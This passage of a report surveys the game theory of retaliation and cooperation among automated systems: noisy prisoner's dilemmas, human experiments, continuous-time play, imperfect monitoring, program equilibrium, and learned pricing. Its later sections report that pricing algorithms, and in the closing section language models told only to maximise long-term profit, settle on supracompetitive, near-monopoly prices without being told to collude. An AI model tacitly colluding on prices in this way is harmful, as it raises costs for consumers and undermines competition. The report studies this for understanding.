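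This probably explains much of what Wu and Axelrod (1995) found in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which compared the three approaches in tournaments, simulations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors. Contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster once the others had adapted. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. The choice for an automated system therefore depends on the rival's software, and because the designer usually can't inspect it, there is an argument for generous tit-for-tat.

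### People playing with errors

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 volunteers at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas on computers for money. After each round a game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing, so games averaged about eight rounds. In most sessions the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8, and in others with probability 1/16 or not at all. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

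The volunteers were slow to retaliate when they knew that errors occurred. In the version where cooperation paid best, players kept cooperating after their partner's first defection 42 per cent of the time without errors, 77 per cent with an error rate of 1/16 and 66 per cent with 1/8. Many said afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to error. Once they had begun to punish, they returned to cooperation in the next round 19 per cent of the time without errors, 47 per cent with an error rate of 1/16 and 32 per cent with 1/8. The researchers couldn't explain why people forgave more at the lower error rate than at the higher one.

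This leniency carried a risk that the players seem to have sensed. In that version, two cooperators got 6 points each, a lone defector 8, its victim −2, and two defectors nothing. The calculation above gives a forgiveness limit of three quarters for these payoffs, so the players could safely forgive often. In the version where cooperation was least rewarding, the limit falls to one third, and players were much less lenient and cooperated in only 32 per cent of rounds.

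Few people played plain tit-for-tat. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the share of players using each of 20 rules. In the three versions of the game where cooperation was worthwhile and the error rate was 1/8, tit-for-tat's share was 6 to 9 per cent. About 60 per cent of players waited for two or three defections before responding. Some of them then forgave, and others never cooperated again. The estimated share for win-stay, lose-shift was zero. That rule requires a player to start cooperating right after both sides have defected, which the researchers had expected most people to find odd.

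Contrition may have been more common than those estimates suggest, because the list of 20 rules didn't include it. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a similar rule added, called Payback. Under this rule, a player who has defected alone cooperates while the partner retaliates, and then both resume cooperating. In the versions with errors, Payback accounted for 7 to 15 per cent of players, and tit-for-tat's share dropped to zero in four of the experiment's six versions. For the best-paying version with errors of 1/8, the researchers calculated that two tit-for-tat players could expect 30.6 points each from a game, two Payback players 38.8, and two players who always tried to cooperate 42.

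Similar rules are hard to tell apart in games this short, so the exact shares are less reliable than the general finding of leniency. But FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the main experiment in 2016. Players took an average of 1.3 seconds per decision, so giving someone the benefit of the doubt doesn't need long deliberation, and a program written to do it could take a millisecond.

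### Where the remedies fail

An opponent can exploit predictable forgiveness. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, was among the most popular rules in the Harvard experiment. A player who defects every other round never triggers it, and with Axelrod's payoffs would alternate between 5 and 3 points, averaging 4. Some volunteers reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partner would blame the errors, but such rules were too rare to show up reliably in the estimates. Software might find the weakness sooner, since a program playing 1,000 rounds a second could try thousands of defection patterns before anyone noticed.

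Random forgiveness below the limit is safe from this kind of probing. A rival could estimate g to within about five percentage points by defecting a hundred times and counting the retaliations, but it would gain nothing from knowing g. However, the limit depends on the rival's payoffs, which are hard to know. If a lone defection were worth 5.5 points to the rival instead of 5, the limit would fall from one third to one sixth, and a player still forgiving a third of defections would give the rival a reason to defect.

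Contrition has a different weakness. A side can make amends only if it knows that it erred. The computer notified the volunteers at Harvard of their errors, but CyberBot II received no indication that it was deleting references instead of repairing them, and the Patriot battery received none that its target was a British Tornado.

Misreading causes the same trouble. Suppose both sides are contrite and South misreads North's cooperation as a defection. South retaliates, believing itself in good standing. North sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates, South sees the same in return, and the two alternate just as plain tit-for-tat players would. If they reach mutual defection while each believes the other began it, neither will cooperate first. Herrera, in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, describes this trap between states with conflicting accounts of their past, and argues that escaping it takes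 a willingness to restore cooperation even when convinced that the other side started the conflict and hasn't apologised. This willingness is a form of generosity and carries the same risks.

All these rules also allow some retaliation after an error, and real harm is harder to undo than a loss of points in a game. Generous tit-for-tat averages two retaliations per error, but about one error in eight leads to five or more. Suppose each retaliation had a 10 per cent chance of doing something irreversible, such as sinking a crewed ship. An error would then lead to irreversible harm 10 per cent of the time between contrite players who knew their own mistakes, and about 17 per cent of the time between generous ones. With one error every 5,000 rounds, the contrite pair could expect to go well over a century before causing irreversible harm if they played one round a day, but less than a minute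 if they played 1,000 rounds a second.

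## Whether faster replies make cooperation easier or harder

In the error calculations above, speed only did harm, because more rounds per second meant more errors before a person could step in. But faster replies also give a defector less time to profit. Economists have studied both effects, mostly by asking when competing firms can keep a price agreement. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how clearly each side can see what the other did.

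### When each side sees the other's moves

Suppose North and South play the prisoner's dilemma continuously for one minute and earn the usual payoffs per second instead of per round. Either can switch at any moment, and each takes half a second to reply. If North defects at the start, it earns 5 points a second instead of 3 until South replies, a gain of 1 point. Both then defect for the remaining 59.5 seconds. North earns 1 point a second instead of 3 during that time, a loss of 119 points. North ends up 118 points worse off than if both had cooperated throughout.

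With a lag of ten seconds, North would gain 20 points by defecting and lose 100. With a lag of 30 seconds, it would gain 60 and lose 60. North gains more than it loses by defecting only when the time left is less than twice the lag. In this game the lag is half a second, so that happens only in the last second.

Cooperation of this kind can be bad for everyone else. In the early 1990s a computer system called ATPCO let US airlines change their fares quickly and watch each other's. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) cites the US Department of Justice's view that this helped the airlines keep prices high, which cost consumers up to 2 billion dollars.

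South can foresee, though, that North will defect in the last second, and so defect slightly earlier. North can foresee that and defect earlier still, and so on. In a game with a known number of rounds, this reasoning extends back to the first round, and two players who follow it never cooperate.

Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, developed a theory of games without separate rounds. They treat continuous time as discrete time on "a grid that is infinitely fine". There are always other moments between any given moment and the end, so no move comes immediately before the end, and the backward reasoning fails because it has no starting point. They discard every strategy that some other strategy always matches and sometimes beats, then repeat the process with the strategies that remain. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation from start to finish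 is the only outcome that survives.

Real computers act in separate rounds, however short. Simon and Stinchcombe showed that if the rounds are short enough, the game has a near-equilibrium close to the continuous-time equilibrium. In a near-equilibrium, no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. It is less clear whether two players would settle on it. In 1993, Bergin and MacLeod modelled continuous time differently and found that almost any pattern of play could be stable if it gave each player at least as much as mutual defection.

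### A one-minute game in the laboratory

Because the theories conflicted, Friedman and Oprea had undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, play the game. Each student played 32 games or slightly more, each lasting 60 seconds, and got a new anonymous partner after every game. If both players cooperated, each earned 10 points. A player who cooperated alone earned nothing, and the other two payoffs varied.

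In the continuous version, players could switch whenever they liked and saw each other's switches almost at once. In the second, the researchers divided the minute into eight parts of 7.5 seconds, and players learned each other's choices only at the end of each part. In the third, only one choice counted. The table shows the share of time that the median pair spent in mutual cooperation once behaviour had settled.

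| Lone defector's payoff | Payoff from mutual defection | Continuous | Eight parts | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75.0% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

The players, payoffs and length of the game were comparable across the versions, so the differences are good evidence that reply speed itself matters. The computer picked the starting moves at random. Of the pairs that did not start out cooperating, 95 per cent reached cooperation, typically in under three seconds. The median reply to a defection took 0.62 seconds. Most players who stopped cooperating for good did so in the last three seconds of the game.

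Earlier defections rarely turned into feuds. When someone broke off cooperation with more than ten seconds to go, that player was the first to return to it in 82 per cent of cases, and the other player offered to resume in another 16 per cent. The players had an advantage over the tit-for-tat programs in the last section, because every switch they saw on the screen had really happened.

Friedman and Oprea, building on work by the economist Roy Radner, argue that cooperation didn't unravel from the end because players lose very little by waiting too long to defect. Using the payoffs per second from the example above, suppose South plans to defect at a moment North doesn't know. North's best plan is to defect half a second before that. If North instead cooperates until South defects, it misses the 1 point it could have gained by moving first and loses another half point before it can reply.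 That is 1.5 points out of a possible 180, whenever South moves. If North defects ten seconds before South would have, it loses 19 points compared with its best plan. A player who is unsure of the other's timing and willing to accept a loss as small as 1.5 points should therefore wait.

From this they derived a formula for the share of the game that the median pair spends cooperating:

1 − √2 · xτ / (10 − y)

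Here x is the lone defector's payoff, y is the payoff from mutual defection, and τ is the reaction lag as a fraction of the whole game. For x = 18 and y = 4, the formula gives 47 per cent with eight parts, 93 per cent with sixty, and zero with four or fewer. The two economists chose the derivation's strong assumptions partly because they fitted the first results, so new sessions with between 2 and 60 parts provided a better test. In those sessions, cooperation never became established with two or four parts, but it rose as the parts got shorter and, with sixty, came close to the level in continuous play.

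A reaction time of 0.6 seconds is still a delay. *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty* reports a later experiment that eliminated people's natural decision delay in a simple timing game. Play in continuous time was very different from play in rounds, as the theory predicts.

Both players at Santa Cruz had roughly the same reflexes, but two automated systems may not. The speed of South's replies restrains North, but North's own speed does not. One player in the experiment exploited this by defecting in bursts too short for the partner to react to. The bursts earned a fraction of a penny, and the partner eventually defected in return. A program with a lag of 20 milliseconds could keep doing the same to a slower rival, unless the rival's rule recorded the bursts and punished them later. So each side has a reason to want faster replies than the other, even if both would be content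 with equal speeds.

### When the signal is noisy

Many systems have to infer what the other side did from a price or a volume of network traffic, which may have changed for some other reason. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2012) studies two firms in this position.

Two firms have agreed to hold back output. If both comply, the price averages 6, and if one cheats, it averages 5. Neither can see the other's output. Random changes in demand also move the price, and the average price over a day has a standard deviation of 1.3, so it will fall below 5 on about 22 per cent of days even when both firms comply. The firms can only choose a cutoff and start a price war whenever the average price falls below it.

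Suppose a full day of cheating stops being worthwhile if it raises the chance of a price war by 10 percentage points, and the increase needed to deter a shorter spell is proportionally smaller. If the firms set their output once a day, a cutoff of about 3.5 is enough to deter cheating. A day of cheating then triggers a price war about 13 per cent of the time, and an honest day about 3 per cent of the time. Two honest firms would therefore set off a price war by mistake roughly once in 35 days.

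If the firms instead check the price and change their output 100 times a day, or about every 14 minutes, the average price over each interval is ten times as noisy, with a standard deviation of 13, while cheating still lowers it by only 1. The firms need less deterrence per interval, since 14 minutes of cheating earns little, but they have to base it on a price that looks almost the same whether or not anyone cheats. The best cutoff triggers a price war in 0.5 per cent of the intervals with cheating and 0.4 per cent of the honest ones. With 100 intervals a day, two honest firms have a price war every two and a half days on average.

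If the firms act 10,000 times a day, the average time to a false price war is seven hours. Even this estimate is too favourable, because frequent price wars make the agreement less valuable, so the firms need a bigger threat to protect it.

*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) explains why two firms cannot sustain collusion by checking the price every few minutes but judging it only at midnight. A firm that saw high prices all morning could cheat in the afternoon with little risk of triggering a price war. After a morning of low prices, both firms would want to cut output to avoid one. Expecting this, each would cheat more in the morning, since it would keep all the extra sales while the other firm shared the cost of bringing the price back up.

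### Releasing information in batches

News that reaches the firms during the day causes the trouble, so withholding it may help. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguished three changes that people easily confuse: players can become more patient, which economists represent as a lower interest rate, hold each action fixed for a shorter time, or receive accumulated information sooner. All three changes have the same effect when players see each other's actions perfectly. When signals are noisy, more patience always helps cooperation, but the other two changes make it harder if players are already patient.

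Suppose a trade association in the example collects the prices and reports only the day's average, at midnight. The firms can still change output every 14 minutes, but between reports they can't learn when cheating is safe. A single threat of a price war at midnight now deters cheating in all 100 intervals, whereas before, each interval needed its own threat. A cutoff of about 4 is enough, and the average time to a false price war rises to 15 days.

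| How often the firms set output | When they learn the price | Average time to a false price war |
|---|---|---|
| **Once a day** | Once a day | 35 days |
| **100 times a day** | 100 times a day | 2.5 days |
| **10,000 times a day** | 10,000 times a day | 7 hours |
| **100 times a day** | Once a day | 15 days |
| **10,000 times a day** | Once a day | 15 days |

When the firms receive reports once a day, it makes almost no difference whether they can act 100 or 10,000 times a day. This suggests an alternative to slowing automated systems down: giving them ambiguous information less often. Responses to real cheating would then come later, which may be acceptable between two firms but is less so when one side can do serious harm between reports.

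### Why very fast collusion fails altogether

Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that the problem in the table has no floor. Let Δ be the time between moves. The average price over one interval has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√Δ. The gain from cheating for one interval is proportional to Δ, so the extra chance of punishment must be too. But the chance of a false alarm in an interval shrinks only about as fast as √Δ. A day contains 1/Δ intervals, so the number of false alarms a day grows roughly as

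√Δ / Δ = 1/√Δ

Making the intervals a hundred times shorter therefore produces about ten times as many false alarms. As the interval length Δ approaches zero, losses from price wars cancel the gains from collusion, so the firms earn no more than if they had competed from the start.

Very long intervals are also bad for collusion, because a firm that cheats can profit for a long time before anyone responds. Collusion works best at an interval somewhere in between. In this model, speeding up two slow firms helps them cooperate until they reach that interval, and speeding them up further makes cooperation harder.

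Sannikov and Skrzypacz's proof has three conditions. The firms receive noisy information in a continuous stream without sudden events, they can respond to it quickly, and it depends only on their combined output. Because of the last condition, replacing price wars with fines would not make cooperation possible. If the price falls, nobody can tell from the price which firm caused it. A rule that firm A pays firm B when the price is low would discourage A from overproducing but encourage B to do so. Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed that no scheme of payments based on the price alone solves this problem.

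The cartel that fixed the price of lysine, an amino acid, ran into the same difficulty. Its members first agreed on a target price and watched the market. When the price fell, European executives blamed the American company ADM, whose representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". ADM was overproducing. The members then had their trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and anyone who had sold too much had to buy lysine from those who had sold too little. One cartel's history can't confirm a theorem, and the members may have had other reasons for the change. Still, they could already see the price clearly, and they chose to collect slower information about individual companies instead.

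### Sudden bad news and sudden good news

Fast replies need not ruin cooperation if the signals are sudden events. Suppose an alarm goes off on average once in 100 days when two partners both do their work, and five times in 100 days when one of them shirks. The chance of an alarm in any one hour is then about 1 in 2,400 if both work and 5 in 2,400 if one shirks. However short the interval, an alarm is five times as likely when one partner shirks, so partners lose nothing by reacting to it immediately.

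Now suppose the signal is a success, which comes on average five times in 100 days when both partners work and once when one shirks. The partners would have to punish the absence of a success. An hour passes without one 99.8 per cent of the time when both work and 99.96 per cent of the time when one shirks, so they would learn almost nothing from a single hour. They would learn a great deal from 100 days without a success, which happens 0.7 per cent of the time when both work and 37 per cent of the time when one shirks.

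Pearce and colleagues drew this distinction between bad-news and good-news signals. In their model, bad news can support some cooperation when moves are frequent, though false alarms still limit it. Good news can't support any under those conditions if the players treat each other symmetrically. An automated system that responds to explosions or blocked break-ins has bad-news signals, which are better for cooperation, at least in their timing. One that has to infer compliance from occasional confirmations, such as successful inspections, should wait for many of them before it reacts.

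### A test with noisy prices

The case against fast replies to noise is less intuitive than the case for fast replies to clear actions, and it has weaker experimental support. Bigoni and colleagues had 96 participants at Tilburg University play the two-firm game with the prices given above. Each chose between a low and a high output and saw only the noisy price. Some could change output every period, some every second period and some every third. The researchers calculated that an agreement to keep output low could hold only at the middle speed.

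Over the whole experiment, participants chose the low output 24.7 per cent of the time at the fast speed, 25.4 per cent at the middle speed and 20.5 per cent at the slow speed, but these differences were not statistically significant. Each person played seven games against different partners, and the trend over those games was closer to the prediction. Cooperation declined with experience at the fast and slow speeds but not at the middle one. In the last four games, it was significantly higher at the middle speed than at the slow one, but not significantly higher than at the fast one.

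The experiment shows that the large benefit of speed found at Santa Cruz disappears when players can't see each other's moves, but not that people cooperate less when they can react faster to noise. The fast group cooperated most in the early games, which suggests that people grasp the benefit of a quick reply first and discover the harm false alarms do later, if at all.

### Programs that read each other's code

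A program that can read its rival's code could in principle respond before the rival acts. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this case in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's text as input and then chooses a move in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If North and South both submit it, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3 points. If North submits anything else, South's program defects and North gets at most 1 point. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game has no second round in which to punish a defector.

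This program's weakness is that it requires an exact match. If South's programmer adds a blank line, both programs defect, although they would otherwise behave identically. Two armies or companies that write their software separately would never produce the same text.

A more flexible program would run the other one and copy its move. But if both programs do this, North's runs South's, which runs North's, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) by adding randomness. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies that program's move.

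When two such programs meet, North's program draws a random number and usually goes on to simulate South's. The simulated South draws its own number and usually simulates North's, and the pattern repeats. At every level there is a chance ε that the program cooperates without simulating the other, so eventually one does. Each level above then copies that cooperation, up to the real North. South reaches the same result in the same way. With ε at 5 per cent, this takes 20 runs on average, and more than 100 in 0.6 per cent of cases.

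Oesterheld's program resembles tit-for-tat, except that it copies a predicted move instead of a past one. With the usual payoffs, the upper limit on ε is one third, the same as for forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat. Below that limit, a rival can't gain by defecting more often, because its simulated copy would also defect more often, and Oesterheld's program usually copies the simulated move. When ε is 5 per cent, a program that always defects gets 1.2 points on average, compared with 3 for one that cooperates. This equilibrium is much less brittle than Tennenholtz's because the two programs don't need to share any code.

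Each program's defection is closer to preemption than retaliation, because the program defects when it predicts that the other will, before the other has done any harm. If it misread or wrongly simulated its rival and so predicted defection by mistake, it would attack a program that had done no harm and was not about to.

All of this assumes that the code each side reads is the code the other will run. A government could show an inspector a cooperative program and later install a different one. Smart contracts, programs that run on a public blockchain, come close to meeting the assumption because anyone can inspect what the network will execute. Weapons and trading systems don't, and their owners have strong reasons to keep the code secret, since a rival who can simulate a program can also search it for weaknesses. Even if both sides could verify the code, they wouldn't know what the programs'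 sensors will report, and two transparent programs with noisy sensors could still misread each other.

Recent theoretical work has concentrated on the programs more than on these practical obstacles. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the approach to games with three or more players and to a wider range of outcomes. Few formal models, even from 2025 and 2026, deal directly with a government or company that lets software decide whether to retaliate. The government or company must choose how fast the software should reply, how much evidence it should need and whether a person can overrule it. The models above mostly take the speed and the evidence requirement as given, and none includes a person who can overrule the software.

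## Pricing algorithms that learn to punish

In the models above, people wrote the reaction rules. Some pricing programs work out their own rules by trial and error, and economists have asked whether two of them could learn to retaliate against each other's price cuts. Retaliation would keep prices high and steady, because a seller has little reason to cut its price if it expects its rival to do the same. The best-known experiment found this kind of retaliation. Later studies reproduced both the retaliation and the high prices, but their findings differ on whether the retaliation keeps prices high.

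### How a program learns to set a price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can face and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate in the current row, but sometimes picks one at random to find out what happens. After each move it corrects the one cell it has just used:

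new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future profit. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the cell holds 6.00. If the program earns 0.32 and moves to a row whose best estimate is 6.20, the value in the cell rises to 6.03.

The last term lets a program learn that a price cut has consequences. A cut may raise today's profit, but if the rival responds with low prices, the program ends up in a row with low estimates, and its estimate for cutting falls. The program needs no concept of a rival or a threat to learn this.

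### The market and the profits

In the main experiment, two programs each sold one product, which cost 1 to make. The products were similar but not identical, and customers could also buy neither. In each period, both programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Two sellers who each maximised their own profit in a single period would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93.

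Each program had access only to the two prices from the previous period and its own profit. The two prices could combine in 15 × 15 = 225 ways, and with 15 prices to choose from in each case, each program's table had 3,375 cells. The programs had no information about demand and no way to exchange messages, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate or to punish.

Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain on a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning settings, and the average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. At the settings they examined most closely, it was 85 per cent. Two sellers would achieve about the same gain if both charged 1.78, 21 per cent above the competitive price. The gain fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

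Prices were much lower when punishment could not work. Programs without memory cannot respond to a price cut, and they earned little more than competitive profits. Programs that weighted future profits at 0.35 instead of 0.95 had a profit gain of only 16 per cent, much of which could come from the gaps between the 15 available prices.

The programs began by choosing prices almost entirely at random and did so less and less often. The researchers treated learning as complete when neither program's rule had changed for 100,000 periods. Learning typically took between 400,000 and several million periods, and 850,000 on average at the middle settings. That average equals about eight years if the programs set one price every five minutes, or less than five hours if they set one every 20 milliseconds.

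A company could train its program in a simulation, where a session takes a few seconds of computer time, but much of what the program learned would be useless against a different rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. The programs then adapted in less than a tenth of the original training time, though their profits stayed somewhat lower than before.

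### One forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers took trained pairs of programs and forced one program in each pair to cut its price for a single period. In the following example, the pairs had settled at a price of 1.78.

In period 1 the forced program drops its price to about 1.6, which in this market earns it the most while the rival stays at 1.78. The rival hasn't detected the cut yet, so the forced program earns roughly a tenth more than usual.

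In period 2 the rival cuts its price by 13 per cent, to about 1.54. The forced program follows its own rule again, but it doesn't go back to 1.78. On average it charges slightly more than the rival. Both prices are well below the old level, though still above the competitive price of 1.47.

From period 3 the prices rose together, and in most cases they returned to their original levels after five to seven periods. The program forced to cut its price gained in one period and lost in several. Overall, its profit fell by 3 to 4 per cent, with later periods counting for less. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of sessions.

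The size of the rival's reply hardly depended on the size of the cut. A cut of one step on the price scale, about 0.04, drew a reply about six times as large, while a very deep cut drew a reply smaller than the cut, so a fixed loop gain can't describe the cycle. A small cut grew at first, as the actions in a runaway cycle do, but prices recovered because both programs' rules raised prices again from low levels.

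The programs never learned grim trigger, the rule of cooperating until the first defection and never afterward. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the random moves during training. Under grim trigger, the first random price cut would have kept both programs' prices low until further random moves restored cooperation. Like the tit-for-tat players who made errors, the programs needed a way to resume cooperating, and those that found one earned more.

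### Whether the replies are punishment

High prices alone don't show that programs have learned to punish price cuts, because a program may not have learned that a lower price would be more profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices among programs that had no memory or were designed to maximize only current profit, and the threat of retaliation can't explain high prices in either case.

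Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues traced this result in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023) to how those programs explored. The programs' tables started with estimates that were far too high, so a program tried each action until that action's estimate had come down, and it could stop exploring before it had learned enough. When programs without a memory explored at random instead, they settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price that made a profit in a market where the product cost 1. Patient programs with a memory still reached high prices and responded to a forced cut. This answers the objection for the original experiment, though not for every pricing program a company might use.

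When Epivent and Lambin forced one program to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival responded with the same kind of price war. This result is harder to explain. Calvano and colleagues replied that the grim trigger strategy also punishes price rises, because it reacts to any departure from the agreed price. But they admitted that it was puzzling for programs to learn this by trial and error.

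Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of pricing algorithms in the same market, then switched learning off to examine the learned pricing rules. When they forced one algorithm to cut its price, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and 98 per cent of pairs returned to their old prices. When they forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to about 1.51.

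They explain the return to earlier prices without assuming punishment. Once the programs stop learning and exploring, the last two prices determine the next two, so every starting point must lead to some repeating pattern. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same one. Such a pair returns to its usual prices after any disturbance. The 2020 experiment had found the same thing in 92 per cent of its sessions, and Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. But pairs with tables of random numbers also returned to their earlier prices 70 per cent of the time, although they took 14 periods on average, compared with five for the trained pairs.

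Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable plan against each trained program. A single price cut followed by a return to the old rule lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, much as in the original experiment. The best plan, which could include any number of cuts, raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. Calvano and colleagues had concluded that no opponent could gain much by exploiting a trained program. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that earlier test as considering only one changed move at a time, so it could miss a plan that raises profits only after several changes. Most of their own pairs trained for a fixed two million periods rather than until the rules were stable. In five pairs that met the original experiment's standard for stability, the best plan still raised profits by 10.4 per cent.

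The replies make a single price cut unprofitable, but they would not stop a seller that looked for a better plan. The programs keep their prices high partly because they have stopped experimenting. The replies also aren't clearly retaliation under the definition in this report's first section, since a program that responds the same way to a harmful cut and a helpful rise isn't responding to the harm.

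*Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives theoretical conditions under which Q-learning sellers keep prices high without any punishment, and others under which they do so with grim trigger, the threat of permanent punishment for a price cut. Investigators therefore can't tell from high prices alone whether sellers are using punishment, and have to inspect the pricing rules they learned.

### The rules programs learn in the prisoner's dilemma

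A learned pricing rule that covers 225 situations and 15 prices is hard to describe in words. A prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, so a program that remembers one round faces four situations and can learn only 16 rules. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) compared how Q-learning programs and people play this game. A lone defector got 50 points and the other player got 12. Each player got 25 points if both defected and 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperated.

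Like people, the programs cooperated more when the payoff from cooperation was higher and when future payoffs counted for more. At the standard settings, their average cooperation rate never exceeded 60 per cent. Programs with a one-round memory mostly learned one of four strategies: always defect, tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, or a rule that the researchers had not seen in earlier studies. They almost never learned grim trigger. In new laboratory games with 240 people and the most favourable payoffs, variants of tit-for-tat and grim trigger made up 83 to 95 per cent of the estimated human strategies.

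An estimated zero percent of the Harvard volunteers used win-stay, lose-shift, but it became the programs' most common rule in the most favourable games when the programs explored enough. With these payoffs, a player who defects against the rule gets 50 points and then 25 before cooperation resumes, a total of 75, while two rounds of cooperation at 40 points each earn 80. With Axelrod's payoffs the two totals were equal. Programs can therefore learn by trial and error to make defection unprofitable.

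The fourth rule, a failure of learning, is to cooperate only if both sides defected in the previous round. Two programs that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Either could earn more by always defecting, because in every second round it would get 50 points instead of the 48 or 40 that cooperation pays, and the other program's behaviour would not change. Neither learns to do this. The rule was most common when cooperation paid 48, and it became rarer when the programs explored a great deal. Heavy exploration let programs cooperate up to 14 percentage points more than people in the most favourable games, but in several less favourable games people still cooperated about 60 percentage points more.

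Kasberger and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. It cooperated 75 to 80 per cent of the time, largely regardless of the payoffs, so results for one kind of program may not apply to another.

### When one seller reprices faster

Prices can rise even if the pricing algorithms don't learn, as long as one seller reprices faster than the other. Brown and MacKay (2023) argued in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that the faster seller's software commits it to a reaction rule, and the slower seller must then choose its price knowing how the software will respond.

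Suppose North and South have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 12 minus twice its own price plus the other's price. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. A monopolist selling both products would charge 6 for each and earn 36 on each.

Now suppose North sets its price once a week, while South's software responds within minutes with whatever price earns South the most. If North raises its price, South raises its own a little, so North loses fewer customers than if South had kept its price the same. North's best price is now 4.29, and South replies with 4.07. Both earn more than before, and South earns more than North.

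South can do better still by committing to a different rule. If its software always charges 0.9983 times North's price, as profnath's did with bordeebook's, North knows that a price cut would win it almost no customers. North's best price is then 5.99. South charges 5.98, and each earns about 36, as under monopoly. South could earn about 40 by dropping to 4.50, and North would expect a seller free to choose its price to do so. North charges 5.99 only because South's rule prevents that cut. A rule that looks like aggressive undercutting therefore leads to nearly the monopoly price. When profnath used the same rule against bordeebook's fixed markup, prices rose out of control because bordeebook's program did not account for lost sales.

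South follows North's price up as readily as down, so this isn't retaliation. It can also happen with only one fast seller, whereas learned punishment requires two programs that have adapted to each other.

### German petrol stations

Field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have benefited stations without competitors.

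The researchers had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them. Some of those inferences may be wrong. They also couldn't see the programs' rules, and Calvano and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that field studies of this kind typically can't identify what keeps prices high. The petrol results can't show that the programs punished anyone, but they fit two programs adapting to each other somewhat better than one fast seller leading a slow one, because adoption by a single station wasn't enough to raise prices.

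### Language models that set prices

Some economists doubted that Q-learning would matter in real markets because it takes so long to train. Language models come already trained, and some companies, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have begun to use generative AI in pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models in a market like the one in the 2020 experiment. After every period, each model saw all the prices and its own sales. Its instructions, in ordinary language, were to maximise long-term profit. They did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, or that the competitor was a computer.

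The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. With instructions that repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, profits were close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, with instructions that mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those available when the work began.

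A language model writes out reasons for its price, unlike an algorithm that uses a table of numbers. It wrote more about avoiding price wars when given the instructions that led to higher prices. To test whether this reasoning affected the price, the researchers reset a session to an earlier point and replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war from another session. When the model continued, it set substantially higher prices. Reasoning about price wars can therefore raise prices, although the test doesn't show how much it contributed to the original price.

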